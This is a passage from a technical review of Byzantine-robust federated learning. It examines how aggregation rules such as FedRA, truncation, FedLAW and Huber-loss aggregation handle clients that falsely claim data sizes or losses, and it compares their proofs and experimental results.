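| Claim at λ = 5 | 916 | 1,017 | 1,523 |
| Claim at λ = 10 | 1,813 | 2,017 | 3,021 |

On all three data sets, the claims at λ = 5 and λ = 10 exceed the limit. This comparison is generous, because S counts only the 43 smallest of the 45 honest clients. In a long-tailed federation, the two largest often hold most of the data. With the log-normal distribution used for MNIST, the other 43 would typically hold only about 120 images, so even a claim at λ = 1 would be too large.

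On MNIST, the attackers had only about 300 clients of their own to estimate μ and σ from, so their actual claims may have differed considerably from those in the table. But the claims would have to be far smaller to satisfy the condition in most rounds.

Breaking it weakens the bound gradually. The part that comes from the honest average grows roughly with √(q/S), so if S is 120 and the attacker claims 1,813, that part is about four times as large as the printed constant. But the bound then depends on the false claim, which the definition of size-robustness does not allow. FedRA's accuracy stayed almost the same as λ rose to 10, so something other than the proof must explain its performance under these claims.

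### From one client to 44

The definition requires every selected update to have a limited error, but the proposition covers only the update with the lowest score. Yi and colleagues remark that the result extends to the other selected updates with a larger B and a smaller group of honest clients, but they don't state the extended bound. Multi-Krum had a similar gap until Bareilles and colleagues proved its robustness in 2026.

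A simple argument supports the extension. If the server removes at least as many clients as there are attackers and still keeps an attacker, it must have removed an honest client with a higher score. The attacker's score is therefore no higher than some honest client's, as the proof requires. But that honest client may be the largest in the round, and B then contains the square root of the largest honest size instead of the smallest. On MNIST, this can make B up to 83 times as large. The argument fails if the estimator finds too few attackers, because the server may then keep an attacker whose score is higher than every honest client's.

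### The convergence theorem

Yi and colleagues use the proposition to show that training approaches a point where the gradient is small. Let F(w) be the average error of a model with parameters w, and L a limit on how fast its gradient can change. If the server takes steps of size 1/L for T rounds, starting from w₀, the theorem states that

smallest E‖∇F(w)‖² over the rounds ≤ (2L/T)·(F(w₀) − F(w*)) + average over the rounds of ((A·B + C)·‖σ‖₁)²

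where w* is the best model. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second does not, so training can stall where the gradient is still about as long as the error that attackers and noise can cause.

That remaining error may be very large, because the left side measures the gradient's ordinary length while the right side adds up the noise of all parameters. If a model has a million parameters with equal noise, ‖σ‖₁ is 1,000 times the ordinary length of the noise, and its square is a million times the squared length.

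The proof also seems to skip a step, because the proposition limits the average error but the theorem needs a limit on the average squared error. Rare large errors can make the average squared error much bigger than the square of the average error, so the theorem needs an extra argument or a stronger assumption. The theorem also covers plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used the adaptive optimiser Adam. These gaps don't undermine the central idea of the score, but the theorem adds little reason to expect that FedRA will train an accurate neural network.

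### Honest clients that look like liars

The lemma holds only if honest updates differ through noise alone. With non-IID data, honest updates also differ because the clients have different data, and more samples do not remove that difference.

An honest client may have data so unusual that its update stays the same distance from everyone else's whether it has 20 samples or 2,000. Against a neighbour with 20 samples, its Q is 1.41 times as high with 2,000 samples as with 20. A false claim of 2,000 would raise Q just as much. If the neighbour also has 2,000 samples and different data, Q is ten times as high as for two clients with 20 samples each. The factor qᵢ^γ then raises the score further.

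A hospital with many patients of a kind that no other hospital treats could therefore get one of the highest scores in the federation, and FedRA would discard its update, whereas truncation would only reduce its weight. Yi and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of the paper that FedRA has no theoretical guarantee for non-IID data, but they found that it worked well in most of their non-IID tests, in which most clients held data from a single class.

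### What changed after the first version

The 2022 version builds FedRA from the Krum rule of Blanchard and colleagues. It replaces Krum's squared distances with L1 distances, adjusts those for data size, and then adds the penalty factor. In this version the server chooses neighbours by plain L1 distance, and only in the 2023 version does it choose them by Q.

The early proofs covered the L1 form of Krum, which ignores data sizes, so they did not address false claims. One proof assumed a bowl-shaped error surface. The other did not, and the 2023 theorem has the same structure as this second proof. The first version also required γ to be less than 0.5, which excludes the only value the later proof covers.

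Yi and colleagues justified the switch to L1 distances partly by comparing error bounds. With few attackers, Krum's bound grows with the square root of the number of clients n, while theirs grows only with √(ln n). The growth in Krum's bound comes from a constant that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives in full. With five attackers, this constant is 12.6 for 50 clients and 32 for 500.

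That growth turned out to come from the analysis, not from Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved that a slightly modified Krum has a squared error of at most

6·(1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the variance of the honest updates, with f attackers among n clients. This is 6.75 for five attackers among 50 clients, and about 6.1 for five among 500. The theoretical case for L1 distances is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2022. The experimental case remains, since FedRA was more accurate with L1 distances than with squared ones in the first version's tests with IID data and a fixed number of attackers.

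The first version used a fourth data set, Adult, for predicting people's incomes. With non-IID data and label flipping, FedRA's accuracy on Adult changed with the size of the false claims, and Yi and colleagues listed this as a case where the defence may fail. The revised paper leaves Adult out.

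## 2023: the four ways of handling data sizes tested against each other

A server can ignore claimed data sizes, trust them, truncate them or, as FedRA does, judge them together with the updates. Yi and colleagues tested all four approaches under the same attacks. FedRA's proof does not cover the settings they used, so these experiments are the main evidence for the method.

### Three federations under attack

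The experiments divided MNIST among 3,025 clients, CIFAR-10 among 3,115 and MIND among 2,880. Data sizes followed a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation multiplies the size by 20, and averaged about 20 samples per client. The server drew 50 clients per round and trained small neural networks for up to 10,000 rounds on images and 15,000 on news articles.

A tenth of the clients were malicious. They used label flipping, LIE or Optimize to produce their updates, and each claimed μ + λσ samples, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. Even at λ = 10, an MNIST attacker claimed only about 1,800 images, while the largest honest client held 6,820. The table shows the share of the total weight that five attackers would get if the server trusted their claimed sizes and the other 45 clients each held the average amount of data.

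| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 53% | 68% | 84% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 60% | 74% | 88% | 93% |
| MIND | 10% | 59% | 74% | 87% | 93% |

The attackers therefore have a majority from λ = 1 onwards. In most rounds their share is even higher, because a few very large clients raise the average and most rounds include none of them. Even at λ = 0, most attackers make a false claim. On MNIST they claim about 20 images, though about two thirds of clients hold only one.

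Yi and colleagues compared FedRA with truncation and with all the size-ignoring and size-trusting rules from 2017 to 2019 except AFA. For truncation, the server computed a new threshold each round, then took a trimmed mean weighted by the truncated sizes. Without a defence, the server used FedAdam, which averages updates as FedAvg does but adapts the step size for each parameter.

### What ignoring data sizes costs when nobody attacks

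The first version of the paper compares existing rules in federations without attackers. In the non-IID runs, most clients held data from only one class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first three rows show the rules that trust claimed data sizes.

| | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | MIND, IID | MIND, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted average | 99.33 | 99.22 | 64.88 | 57.71 | 69.48 | 68.15 |
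| Norm bounding | 99.35 | 99.15 | 65.25 | 57.73 | 69.45 | 67.60 |
| RFA | 99.27 | 99.05 | 64.54 | 55.47 | 69.27 | 67.61 |
| Equally weighted average | 98.78 | 98.64 | 53.22 | 52.24 | 67.00 | 62.93 |
| Trimmed mean | 98.76 | 98.66 | 55.15 | 53.97 | 68.25 | 61.05 |
| Multi-Krum | 98.85 | 98.83 | 53.51 | 53.35 | 67.12 | 63.86 |
| Bulyan | 98.81 | 98.72 | 55.45 | 54.07 | 68.18 | 62.51 |
| Krum | 86.56 | 34.70 | 53.76 | 20.58 | 61.47 | 54.35 |
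| Median | 87.44 | 44.78 | 34.51 | 19.30 | 64.76 | 57.45 |

Every rule that ignored data sizes did worse than every rule that trusted them on all three data sets. The gap between the two plain averages was half a point on MNIST but almost 12 points on CIFAR-10 with IID data. About 33 of the 50 MNIST clients in a round hold a single image. The variance formula σ²/q implies that the equally weighted average is at least as noisy as a gradient computed on 76 pooled images, although a round contains nearly 1,000 images on average. MNIST is probably easy enough for the model to learn well despite this noise.

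The median and Krum performed especially badly on non-IID data. If only a tenth of the clients hold images of a given digit, only their updates train the model to recognise it. The middle value of each parameter then usually comes from a client with no images of that digit. Krum uses one client's update per round, so in most rounds its model learns from only one class.

Yi and colleagues also varied how uneven the data sizes were. Ignoring the sizes hurt performance more when they followed a log-normal distribution than when they followed a bell curve, and the harm grew with the spread. They concluded that it made no difference whether the data were IID. Their table does not quite support this, because moving from IID to non-IID data shrinks the gap between the two plain averages from 11.7 points to 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and widens it from 2.5 to 5.2 on MIND.

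Results on data from real users were mixed. In news recommendation on MIND, equal weights lowered the AUC from 66.56 to 64.24. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, they lowered the share of cases in which the right film was among the model's top ten from 67.1% to 59.0%. But on four data sets from LEAF, a set of benchmarks for federated learning, equal weights made almost no difference:

| | Size weights | Equal weights |
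|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 80.19 | 80.01 |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 87.16 | 87.52 |
| Shakespeare | 47.80 | 47.97 |
| Reddit | 11.73 | 11.68 |

Portnoy and colleagues had found that ignoring data sizes lowered accuracy on the Shakespeare dataset, but the drop was largest with the median, which the LEAF comparison does not include.

The main experiments therefore use federations in which data sizes matter a great deal. This favours FedRA over rules that ignore data size, and its advantage may be much smaller in federations like those in LEAF. The no-attack comparison also leaves out truncation and FedRA. The operator of a rarely attacked server would need to know how much accuracy FedRA loses by discarding honest clients.

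### Five attackers in every round

In the simplest attack experiments, the data were IID and every round had the same number of attackers. The table shows the percentage accuracy on MNIST under LIE.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (FedAdam) | 92.52 | 16.09 |
| RFA | 99.05 | 19.24 |
| Truncation | 93.83 | 93.25 |
| Best size-ignoring rule | 94.50 | 94.50 |
| FedRA | 99.20 | 99.20 |

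FedRA stayed at 99.20% for every λ, just below the 99.33% the size-weighted average reached without attackers. The best size-ignoring rule was 4.7 points lower. False claims did not affect it, but it used less information from large clients and could not reliably remove updates designed to look normal.

RFA did almost as well as FedRA at λ = 0. The 0.15-point difference is 15 of the 10,000 test images and could easily be chance. At λ = 10, RFA did hardly better than no defence. The attackers then had about 90% of the weight, far more than the half that RFA's geometric median can withstand.

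On CIFAR-10, LIE left the undefended model with an accuracy of 13.43% at λ = 0, and guessing would give 10%. The poisoned updates ruined the model without large claimed data sizes, so a higher λ could do little further damage. This experiment can show whether a defence stops LIE, but not much about how harmful false data sizes are.

### How much damage the false sizes add

The effect of inflating data sizes is clearer with label flipping, because label flipping does little harm by itself. The next table shows how the undefended model's accuracy changed as the attackers claimed larger data sizes. These runs used non-IID data and a varying number of attackers per round.

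| | No attackers | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.22 | 98.67 | 97.55 | 96.78 | 93.42 | 87.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.71 | 50.70 | 34.62 | 29.33 | 17.06 | 14.20 |

On CIFAR-10, flipped labels cost seven points at λ = 0, and the larger claims cost another 36. The attackers used the same method throughout and changed only their claimed sizes, so this is strong evidence that false sizes can turn a weak attack into a severe one. (The figures without attackers come from the first version of the paper, so the comparison with them is less exact.)

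Surprisingly, the MNIST model still reached 87.58% accuracy when the attackers had about 91% of the weight. One likely reason is that most of them had only one image to train on, so their updates were short, and claiming 1,800 images did not make them longer. LIE and Optimize do not have this limitation because the attacker computes the malicious update directly.

### When the number of attackers varies

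When Yi and colleagues let the number of attackers vary from round to round, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and truncation were all less accurate than with a fixed number. These rules are set up for a fixed number of attackers, so they let some through in rounds with more attackers than that and exclude honest clients in rounds with fewer.

FedRA's accuracy still hardly changed with λ. With IID data, it was about as accurate as the best rule that ignores data sizes, or more accurate. Its weakest result in the first version was against label flipping on MNIST, where its estimator removed too many clients.

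Yi and colleagues also replaced the estimator with fixed numbers of attackers, one too low and one too high. FedRA was consistently more accurate on MNIST with the estimator than with either fixed number. This shows that adapting to each round helps, but the comparison was an easy one because both fixed numbers were deliberately wrong. Giving the server the true number in every round would show how much accuracy FedRA loses because of the estimator's mistakes.

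### Clients with data from one class

FedRA's theory does not apply to non-IID data, so these experiments are a harder test. The table gives the accuracy on MNIST for different numbers of attackers when most clients held images of a single digit.

| | Label flipping, λ = 0 | Label flipping, λ = 10 | LIE, λ = 0 | LIE, λ = 10 | Optimize, λ = 0 | Optimize, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (FedAdam) | 98.67 | 87.58 | 90.59 | 19.13 | 10.36 | 11.35 |
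| Norm bounding | 99.03 | 95.81 | 97.61 | 19.98 | 95.92 | 11.35 |
| RFA | 98.99 | 95.78 | 98.46 | 19.46 | 95.62 | 11.35 |
| Truncation | 88.88 | 87.28 | 51.37 | 44.93 | 11.24 | 13.34 |
| Best size-ignoring rule | 98.49 | 98.49 | 89.87 | 89.87 | 96.94 | 96.94 |
| FedRA | 95.28 | 95.31 | 99.00 | 99.04 | 98.48 | 98.60 |

FedRA did best under LIE and Optimize at every λ. Its accuracy rose slightly as the claimed sizes grew, perhaps because larger claims made the attackers easier to identify. Under Optimize, the accuracy of RFA, which trusts claimed sizes, dropped from 95.62% at λ = 0 to 8.56% at λ = 1, the first setting in which the attackers have more than half of the average weight. The repeated value of 11.35% is the share of 1s among the MNIST test images, so these models probably labelled every image a 1.

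Under label flipping, however, FedRA reached only about 95% accuracy, compared with 98.49% for Multi-Krum. Norm bounding and RFA also beat FedRA at every λ. For λ up to 2, even the undefended server was more accurate. Label flipping did so little damage in these cases that FedRA lost more accuracy by discarding honest clients than it gained by removing attackers.

Yi and colleagues attribute the loss to honest clients with a lot of data from one class. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Suppose one client holds 5,000 images of one digit. The other clients then share the remaining 1,000, enough for only about 50 clients of average size, compared with about 300 for a digit that is spread more evenly. A round of 50 clients would usually include at most one of those 50. The large client's update therefore has few or no similar updates near it, but under FedRA the update from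 a client that claims 5,000 images should be especially close to the others.

A false label does not make an update stand out much, so the attackers' scores stay low enough that such honest clients can have the highest in the round. If the server discards the client with 5,000 images whenever it takes part, the model loses most of its examples of that digit. The drop of about four points from training without attackers would correspond to misreading 40% of the images of a single digit. The published accuracies cover all digits together, so they don't show whether the errors were concentrated on one digit.

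The estimator may also be partly responsible. In the first version's experiments with non-IID data and a fixed number of attackers, FedRA was more accurate on MNIST than the best size-ignoring rule, even under label flipping. It fell behind only when the number of attackers varied and the server had to estimate it. If the estimate were too high, the server would remove more of the unusual honest clients.

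### Why truncation did worse than in its authors' tests

In Portnoy and colleagues' own experiments, truncation followed by a robust average caused "almost no penalty" compared with an unattacked server that used all the weights. In those of Yi and colleagues, it was about six points less accurate than FedRA on MNIST under LIE with IID data, and about 50 points less accurate with non-IID data. The two sets of MNIST experiments differ in several ways:

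| | Truncation's original tests | FedRA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 3,025 |
| Average images per client | 600 | 20 |
| Clients per round | 100 | 50 |
| Threshold | set once, before training | set again in every round |
| Averaging rules after truncation | mean, median, trimmed mean | trimmed mean |
| Malicious updates | reversed signs, flipped labels | flipped labels, LIE, Optimize |

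Truncation worked as intended in both cases, limiting five attackers with very large claimed data sizes to half of the weight. Raising λ further did not increase their share, so truncation's accuracy barely changed between λ = 1 and λ = 10. Under LIE with non-IID data, for example, it stayed between 44.6% and 45.4%.

The results differ because attackers with half the weight can do more damage with LIE than by reversing signs. Trimming often removes values with reversed signs, but it leaves most of LIE's values in place and removes honest ones instead. Clients in Portnoy and colleagues' test also held 30 times as much data on average, so honest updates were probably less scattered, which would have narrowed the range in which attackers' values could escape trimming.

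The trimmed mean, as Portnoy and colleagues define it, may make matters worse because the server drops a fixed fraction of the values, counting each client once, and then weighs the remaining values by data size. Clients with more data tend to send longer updates, so their values are often the most extreme. In a round with 45 honest MNIST clients, about 30 hold one image each. If trimming mostly removes the ten largest honest clients, the other 35 might hold 40 images between them. Five attackers that claim only 20 images each would then have 100 of the remaining 140 images, or 71% of the weight.

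This could explain why truncation did badly even at λ = 0, where there are no very large claims to cut. Under label flipping with non-IID data, it reached 88.88%, compared with 98.67% for the server with no defence.

A varying number of attackers also undermines the threshold. About one round in eight contains eight or more attackers, and eight attackers can get 80% of the weight when the threshold is set for five. Portnoy and colleagues avoided this on MNIST by using every client in every round.

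These results count against only one combination, truncation at 50% followed by a trimmed mean. RFA was nearly as accurate as FedRA under LIE at λ = 0, where the attackers had about a tenth of the average weight. A server could truncate the claimed sizes to keep the attackers' share well below half, then apply RFA. With a limit of 30%, RFA's result would lie at most 3.5 times as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update, whatever sizes the attackers claimed. This holds only if there are no more attackers than the server expects, and the lower threshold would reduce the claimed sizes of more honest clients. Yi and colleagues did not test truncation with RFA, which would be a more demanding comparison for FedRA.

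### Attacks that the experiments leave out

The attackers in these experiments do not adapt to FedRA. They choose their updates with methods from 2019 and their claimed data sizes with a separate formula, although FedRA checks whether the two match. LIE, for instance, bases its shift on the spread of all honest updates. Most of those updates come from clients with very little data, so the shift stands out in an update from a client that claims 1,800 images.

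An attacker that knew how clients are scored could shift its update less the more data it claimed, and so stay just below the scores of unusual honest clients. The label-flipping results suggest that this would be possible with non-IID data, since some honest clients already score higher than attackers. Attackers could also claim different sizes, or fewer samples than the mean. A malicious client that holds thousands of samples could report them truthfully and send an update with little noise. Yi and colleagues did not test any of these strategies or any backdoor attack.

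They also fixed the share of malicious clients at 10%. A more realistic share would be 0.1%, or three attackers among the 3,025 MNIST clients. Only about one round in 20 would then include an attacker, and accuracy in the other 19 would matter more than resistance to attack.

The comparison favours the size-ignoring rules in one respect, because the tables show only the best of them for each attack. A real server has to choose a rule before it knows which attack it will face. Multi-Krum was best against label flipping on non-IID MNIST, but another rule may have been best against LIE, so no single size-ignoring rule necessarily performs as well across attacks as their row in the tables suggests.

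The results have no error bars, so small differences mean little. The gaps of several points under LIE and Optimize are much harder to attribute to chance, especially as FedRA's accuracy hardly varies across five values of λ. Still, all of these results come from the team that designed the method, and from small models. The CIFAR-10 network classified only about 65% of the test images correctly even without attackers.

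### Other evidence since 2023

A limited search found no independent replication of these experiments and no later paper that uses FedRA as a baseline. It is unclear whether the paper by Yi and colleagues appeared at a conference. The revised preprint has a KDD 2023 header, but this is part of the conference's template. A library catalogue lists the paper as a 2022 working paper.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, from August 2023, gives the idea behind FedRA some independent support. It also starts from the fact that an honest client with more data should send an update closer to the others. Under its rule, an update's influence on the average grows with distance only up to a limit, which is lower for clients with more data. If a client with a lot of data sends a distant update, the rule reduces that update's influence, whereas FedRA would discard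 the update. An honest client with rare data would still lose influence, but would not be excluded completely. The paper does not test FedRA.

*Robust softmax aggregation on blockchain based federated learning with convergence guarantee* (2023) compared several robust rules in federations with unequal data sizes, with and without malicious clients. The median was fairly robust even when 40% of the clients were malicious. In Yi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the median reached only 44.78% on non-IID MNIST with no attackers. The median's performance evidently depends heavily on how the data are divided, and it may do much better when fewer clients hold only one or two samples.

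According to the same paper, its own rule, softmax aggregation, was the only one that withstood differences in both the sizes and the contents of clients' data. But this result comes from comparing federations in which both differed more with federations in which both differed less, so it cannot separate the effect of differing sizes from the effect of differing contents (non-IID data).

*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, published by a different team in April 2025, measured the harm from false data sizes. The team divided non-IID CIFAR-10 data among 100 clients, selected ten per round and had one client claim three times its real data size. If all ten clients in a round hold the same amount of data, the false claim raises that client's weight from 10% to 25%. The client did not poison its update, yet accuracy fell by 2.58 points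 with FedAvg and by 3.2 to 3.79 points with three other training methods.

This supports the finding that false sizes do damage by themselves, at a much smaller scale than the claims Yi and colleagues tested. The team also proposed a defence, FedDua, in which the server estimates each client's data size from its training. They called it the first of its kind and compared it with the same four training methods, none of which checks claimed sizes. They did not cite or test truncation or FedRA, so their results do not show which of the three defences works best.

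## 2024 to 2026: weights the server works out for itself

A server can also ignore claimed data sizes and work out each client's weight from how the client behaves during training. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method, FedLAW, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. Clients in FedLAW never report a data size, so they cannot gain weight by overstating it. But they report how well the model fits their data, and the server cannot check this either.

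### How FedLAW sets the weights

Ordinary training fixes the weights w₁, …, wₙ and looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the weighted average

w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ)

where fᵢ(θ) is the loss, the model's average error on the data of client i. FedLAW looks for the best weights as well as the best parameters. The weights must add up to one, none may be negative or exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. If the server expects b attackers among n clients, it sets s = n − b. Without the cap, the server could minimise the sum by giving all the weight to the one client whose data the model fits best.

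Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends out the current model, and each client returns its gradient vᵢ.
2. The server takes a trial step with the old weights and sends out the resulting model.
3. Each client returns its loss fᵢ on the trial model and a new gradient.
4. The server calculates new weights and uses them, with the gradients from step 1, to take the real step.

To calculate the new weights, the server first gives each client the score

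hᵢ = wᵢ + β(α vᵢ·v̄ − fᵢ)

where α is the step size for the model, β the step size for the weights, and v̄ the weighted average of the new gradients. The product vᵢ·v̄ is positive if the client's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the average, and negative if it points the opposite way. Clients therefore gain weight by reporting a low loss and by agreeing with the others.

The server keeps the s highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. It then shifts the kept scores by the same amount, limiting each to the range from 0 to t, so that they add up to one. Suppose five clients score 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.05, with s = 4 and t = 0.3. The server drops the last client and adds 0.035 to each of the others, which gives weights of 0.285, 0.255, 0.235 and 0.225.

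Parsa and colleagues also tried a simpler version that judges clients by their losses alone. This version took longer to exclude attackers that reverse their gradients but report an ordinary loss.

The extra exchange in each round doubles the communication, although Parsa and colleagues argue that faster learning can make up for most of this. They designed FedLAW for a moderate number of hospitals or banks that take part in every round, and the weights usually settled within 20 rounds. The weights would take much longer to settle with phones. In the MNIST federation of Yi and colleagues, 50 of the 3,025 clients take part in each round, so a client takes part about once in 60 rounds and would need about 1,200 rounds to take part 20 times.

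### Weights that stay almost equal

RFA, truncation and FedRA all use data sizes, although Parsa and colleagues say that existing robust methods give equal weights to all the clients they keep. FedLAW's own weights also have little room to differ. The experiments capped each client's weight at t = 1/(s − 10), where s was the true number of honest clients. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, s is 120 and the cap is 1/110, which is about 9% above an equal share of 1/120. The main robustness proof sets t to 1/s, which makes the weights of all remaining clients equal.

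FedLAW is therefore likely to lose accuracy in long-tailed federations, as rules that ignore data size do. Its experiments could not have shown this, because every client held about the same number of images.

Small clients might have an advantage. If a model labels 90% of images correctly and with confidence, a client with a single image has a 90% chance of a loss near zero. A client with 100 images has about ten errors in its average, so its loss is almost always higher. Unless the gradient term makes up the difference, most one-image clients would outscore the large one. A hospital with unusual patients would be at a similar disadvantage, because the model fits its data badly until it has learned from them.

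### The loss is also self-reported

A malicious client can raise its score by reporting a lower loss than it measured, but the cap limits what it gains. With 20 attackers among 200 clients, s is 180 and t is 1/170, so the attackers can have at most 12% of the weight, whatever they report. The cap protects less against larger groups. If 80 attackers all pass the filter, they can have up to 73% of the weight.

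Parsa and colleagues tested false losses on MNIST with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The data were strongly non-IID, with each image going to a group of clients assigned to its digit with a probability of 90%. The attackers reversed their gradients, added a little noise, and reported a loss of

μ − ρσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' losses. With ρ = 0, the attackers' average weight fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001 in about 22 rounds. With ρ = 0.3 or 1, it took about 28 rounds. Under-reporting the loss therefore gained the attackers only about six rounds.

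The formula resembles the one for plausible data sizes, μ + λσ, but these attackers reported losses at most one standard deviation below the mean. UA-FedRec's attackers claimed data sizes three standard deviations above the mean. Parsa and colleagues left out larger deviations because a server could easily filter out unusually low losses. That is plausible when all clients hold similar amounts of data. In a long-tailed federation, however, many honest clients with one or two images would report losses near zero, so a filter strict enough to catch the attackers would also remove many honest clients.

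The attackers' updates were also easy to recognise, because a reversed gradient makes vᵢ·v̄ strongly negative. LIE's updates look like honest ones, so the product does little to identify them and the reported loss matters more. When Parsa and colleagues tested LIE with 40% attackers on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell below 10% under every rule. This contradicts their argument that such attacks are weak because the malicious gradients closely follow the honest ones. They did not combine LIE with false losses.

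### What the proofs cover

Parsa and colleagues prove that the expected value of FedLAW's average gradient is within a limited distance of the honest clients' mean gradient. The proof assumes that attackers make up less than half of the clients and that their gradients are no longer than the longest honest one. The server can enforce the second condition by clipping. The result guarantees that the model moves in roughly the right direction only if this distance is shorter than the mean gradient. A second theorem shows that training then converges to a neighbourhood of a solution, whose size depends partly on the same distance.

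One version of the proof allows false losses. With b attackers among n clients, its limit on the distance is at least

√(2b²f̄ / (α(n − b)))

where f̄ is the honest clients' average loss. The theorem also requires α to be at most 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradients can change. For a loss that is never negative, this implies that the mean gradient cannot be longer than √(2f̄/α). Comparing the two expressions shows that the guarantee can hold only if

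b² < n − b

With 200 clients, that allows at most 13 attackers, or 6.5%. The main experiments had 20 to 80 attackers, so only test results support FedLAW's resistance to false losses at those numbers.

### How FedLAW performed

The main experiments compared FedLAW with FedAvg and ten robust rules or variants. The next table gives percentage accuracy on the strongly non-IID MNIST data with 80 of the 200 clients attacking. In the mixed attack, some attackers reversed their gradients and others sent randomly altered copies of the shared model.

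| Attack | FedLAW | Best other robust rule | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.45 | 87.53 | 56.11 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.41 | 83.80 | 10.00 |
| Backdoor | 87.88 | 81.45 | 79.74 |
| Mixed | 87.47 | 85.47 | 68.28 |
| LIE | 70.10 | 82.69 | 84.22 |

FedLAW's accuracy varied little under the first four attacks. Bulyan was usually the best alternative, even though its proof allows far fewer than 80 attackers. Under LIE, however, FedLAW was 14 points less accurate than FedAvg, probably because it excluded honest clients with unusual data and kept attackers whose updates looked typical.

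The server was given the true number of attackers in all these tests. When this number is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s = n and lowering s gradually during training. With only 20 attackers, FedLAW missed about six of them under the mixed attack on the same data, even though it had the true number. Its advantage over FedAvg under label flipping also shrank to about 1.5 points.

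### Huber-loss aggregation trusts the claimed sizes

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2024, weighs updates by data size. The server looks for the point z that minimises

q₁φ₁(‖z − g₁‖) + q₂φ₂(‖z − g₂‖) + … + qₙφₙ(‖z − gₙ‖)

Each φᵢ is a Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold Tᵢ and in a straight line beyond it. Nearby updates therefore count as in an ordinary average, and distant ones as in RFA's geometric median. The threshold is

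Tᵢ = T₀ + M/√qᵢ

with constants T₀ and M, so it is lower for clients with more data.

The paper proves that, for IID data, unequal data sizes hardly increase the error if there are few attackers. Its experiments with 500 clients, a fifth of them malicious, support this: the rule worked almost as well on MNIST with unequal sizes as with equal ones, even under an attack designed to defeat it. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean did somewhat worse with unequal sizes.

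All of this assumes the sizes are true. In the paper's threat model, attackers can change only their gradients, and none of the experiments included a false size.

A client can still gain influence by claiming more data, even with a lower threshold. Beyond the threshold, an update pulls with a force of qᵢTᵢ = qᵢT₀ + M√qᵢ, which grows with the claimed size. The experiment with unequal sizes used Tᵢ = 2/√qᵢ, which makes the maximum pull 2√qᵢ. With this setting, a client that claims a hundred times its real data size pulls up to ten times as hard, compared with a hundred times in RFA.

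This makes the attack harder but still possible. In the earlier example of 45 honest clients with 20 samples each, five attackers that all send the same distant update defeat RFA once each claims more than 180 samples. With the Huber rule, each must claim more than 1,620. If each claims 2,000, the result stays within 0.04 of the malicious update, wherever the attackers place it. A positive T₀, which the theory requires, would help the attackers further, because the maximum pull then grows in proportion to the claimed size when that size is very large.

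The paper's step-by-step procedure for finding z omits the factors qᵢ that appear in this formula. A server that followed the procedure literally would use data sizes only to set the thresholds. Claiming more data would then reduce a client's maximum influence, but honest large clients would also lose the extra weight that makes their data useful.

Parsa and colleagues included the Huber rule in their comparison. With 20 attackers, label flipping and moderately non-IID data, it reached 92.48% on MNIST, almost the same as FedLAW's 92.63%. With 80 attackers and strongly non-IID data, it fell to 54.84%. The Huber theory doesn't cover these conditions, since it assumes a small share of attackers and data that differ only moderately between clients.

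### A general theory of unequal weights

*Weight for Robustness* (2025) extends the usual definition of a robust averaging rule to clients with different weights. It addresses asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model without waiting for every client. The new definition takes a list of updates and a list of positive weights, and limits how far the result may lie from the honest updates. If all weights are equal, it reduces to the usual definition. The paper also gives weighted variants of two standard rules and proves that they satisfy the new definition.

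The same approach could work for ordinary rounds. *Weight for Robustness* suggests that weighting clients by sample count may work better than weighting them equally when they compute their gradients on different numbers of samples. But the definition starts from weights the server already has. If the server takes them from the clients' reports, it still needs something like truncation to limit the attackers' share of the total weight.

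Recent experiments still rarely include false data sizes. The attacks on FedLAW and the Huber rule changed only the clients' data, gradients or losses. A limited search found one exception, the April 2025 paper on FedDua, in which a client lied about its data size but did not poison its update.

### Limits on claims and fake clients

Limiting claimed data sizes leaves attackers another way to gain weight, which is to register more clients. In a weighted average, a client that claims kq samples contributes

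kq·g = q·g + q·g + … + q·g (k times)

which is exactly what k clients with q samples each would contribute if they all sent the update g. The total data size in the denominator is also the same. If the server cuts every claim above 40 down to 40, an attacker who wants the weight of 2,000 samples can therefore use 50 clients instead of one.

Inflating one client's data size and adding fake clients are equivalent only within a round. When the server samples clients, one client with a huge claim takes part rarely but may dominate the round when it does, while fifty fake clients take part more often, each with a small weight. Fake clients also work against rules that ignore data sizes, where false claims have no effect. They may be especially useful against Krum, because identical updates are at distance zero and so look like a close group.

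Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared fake and compromised clients by how much they cost an attacker and how much damage they do. A fake client is one the attacker creates, for example by running many simulated phones on one computer. A compromised client is a real participant that the attacker has taken over, along with its data. For their cost estimates, they assumed that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 runs the targeted application. Any device can serve as a fake client, so a fake client costs $1. A compromised client costs $100 because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one that runs the application.

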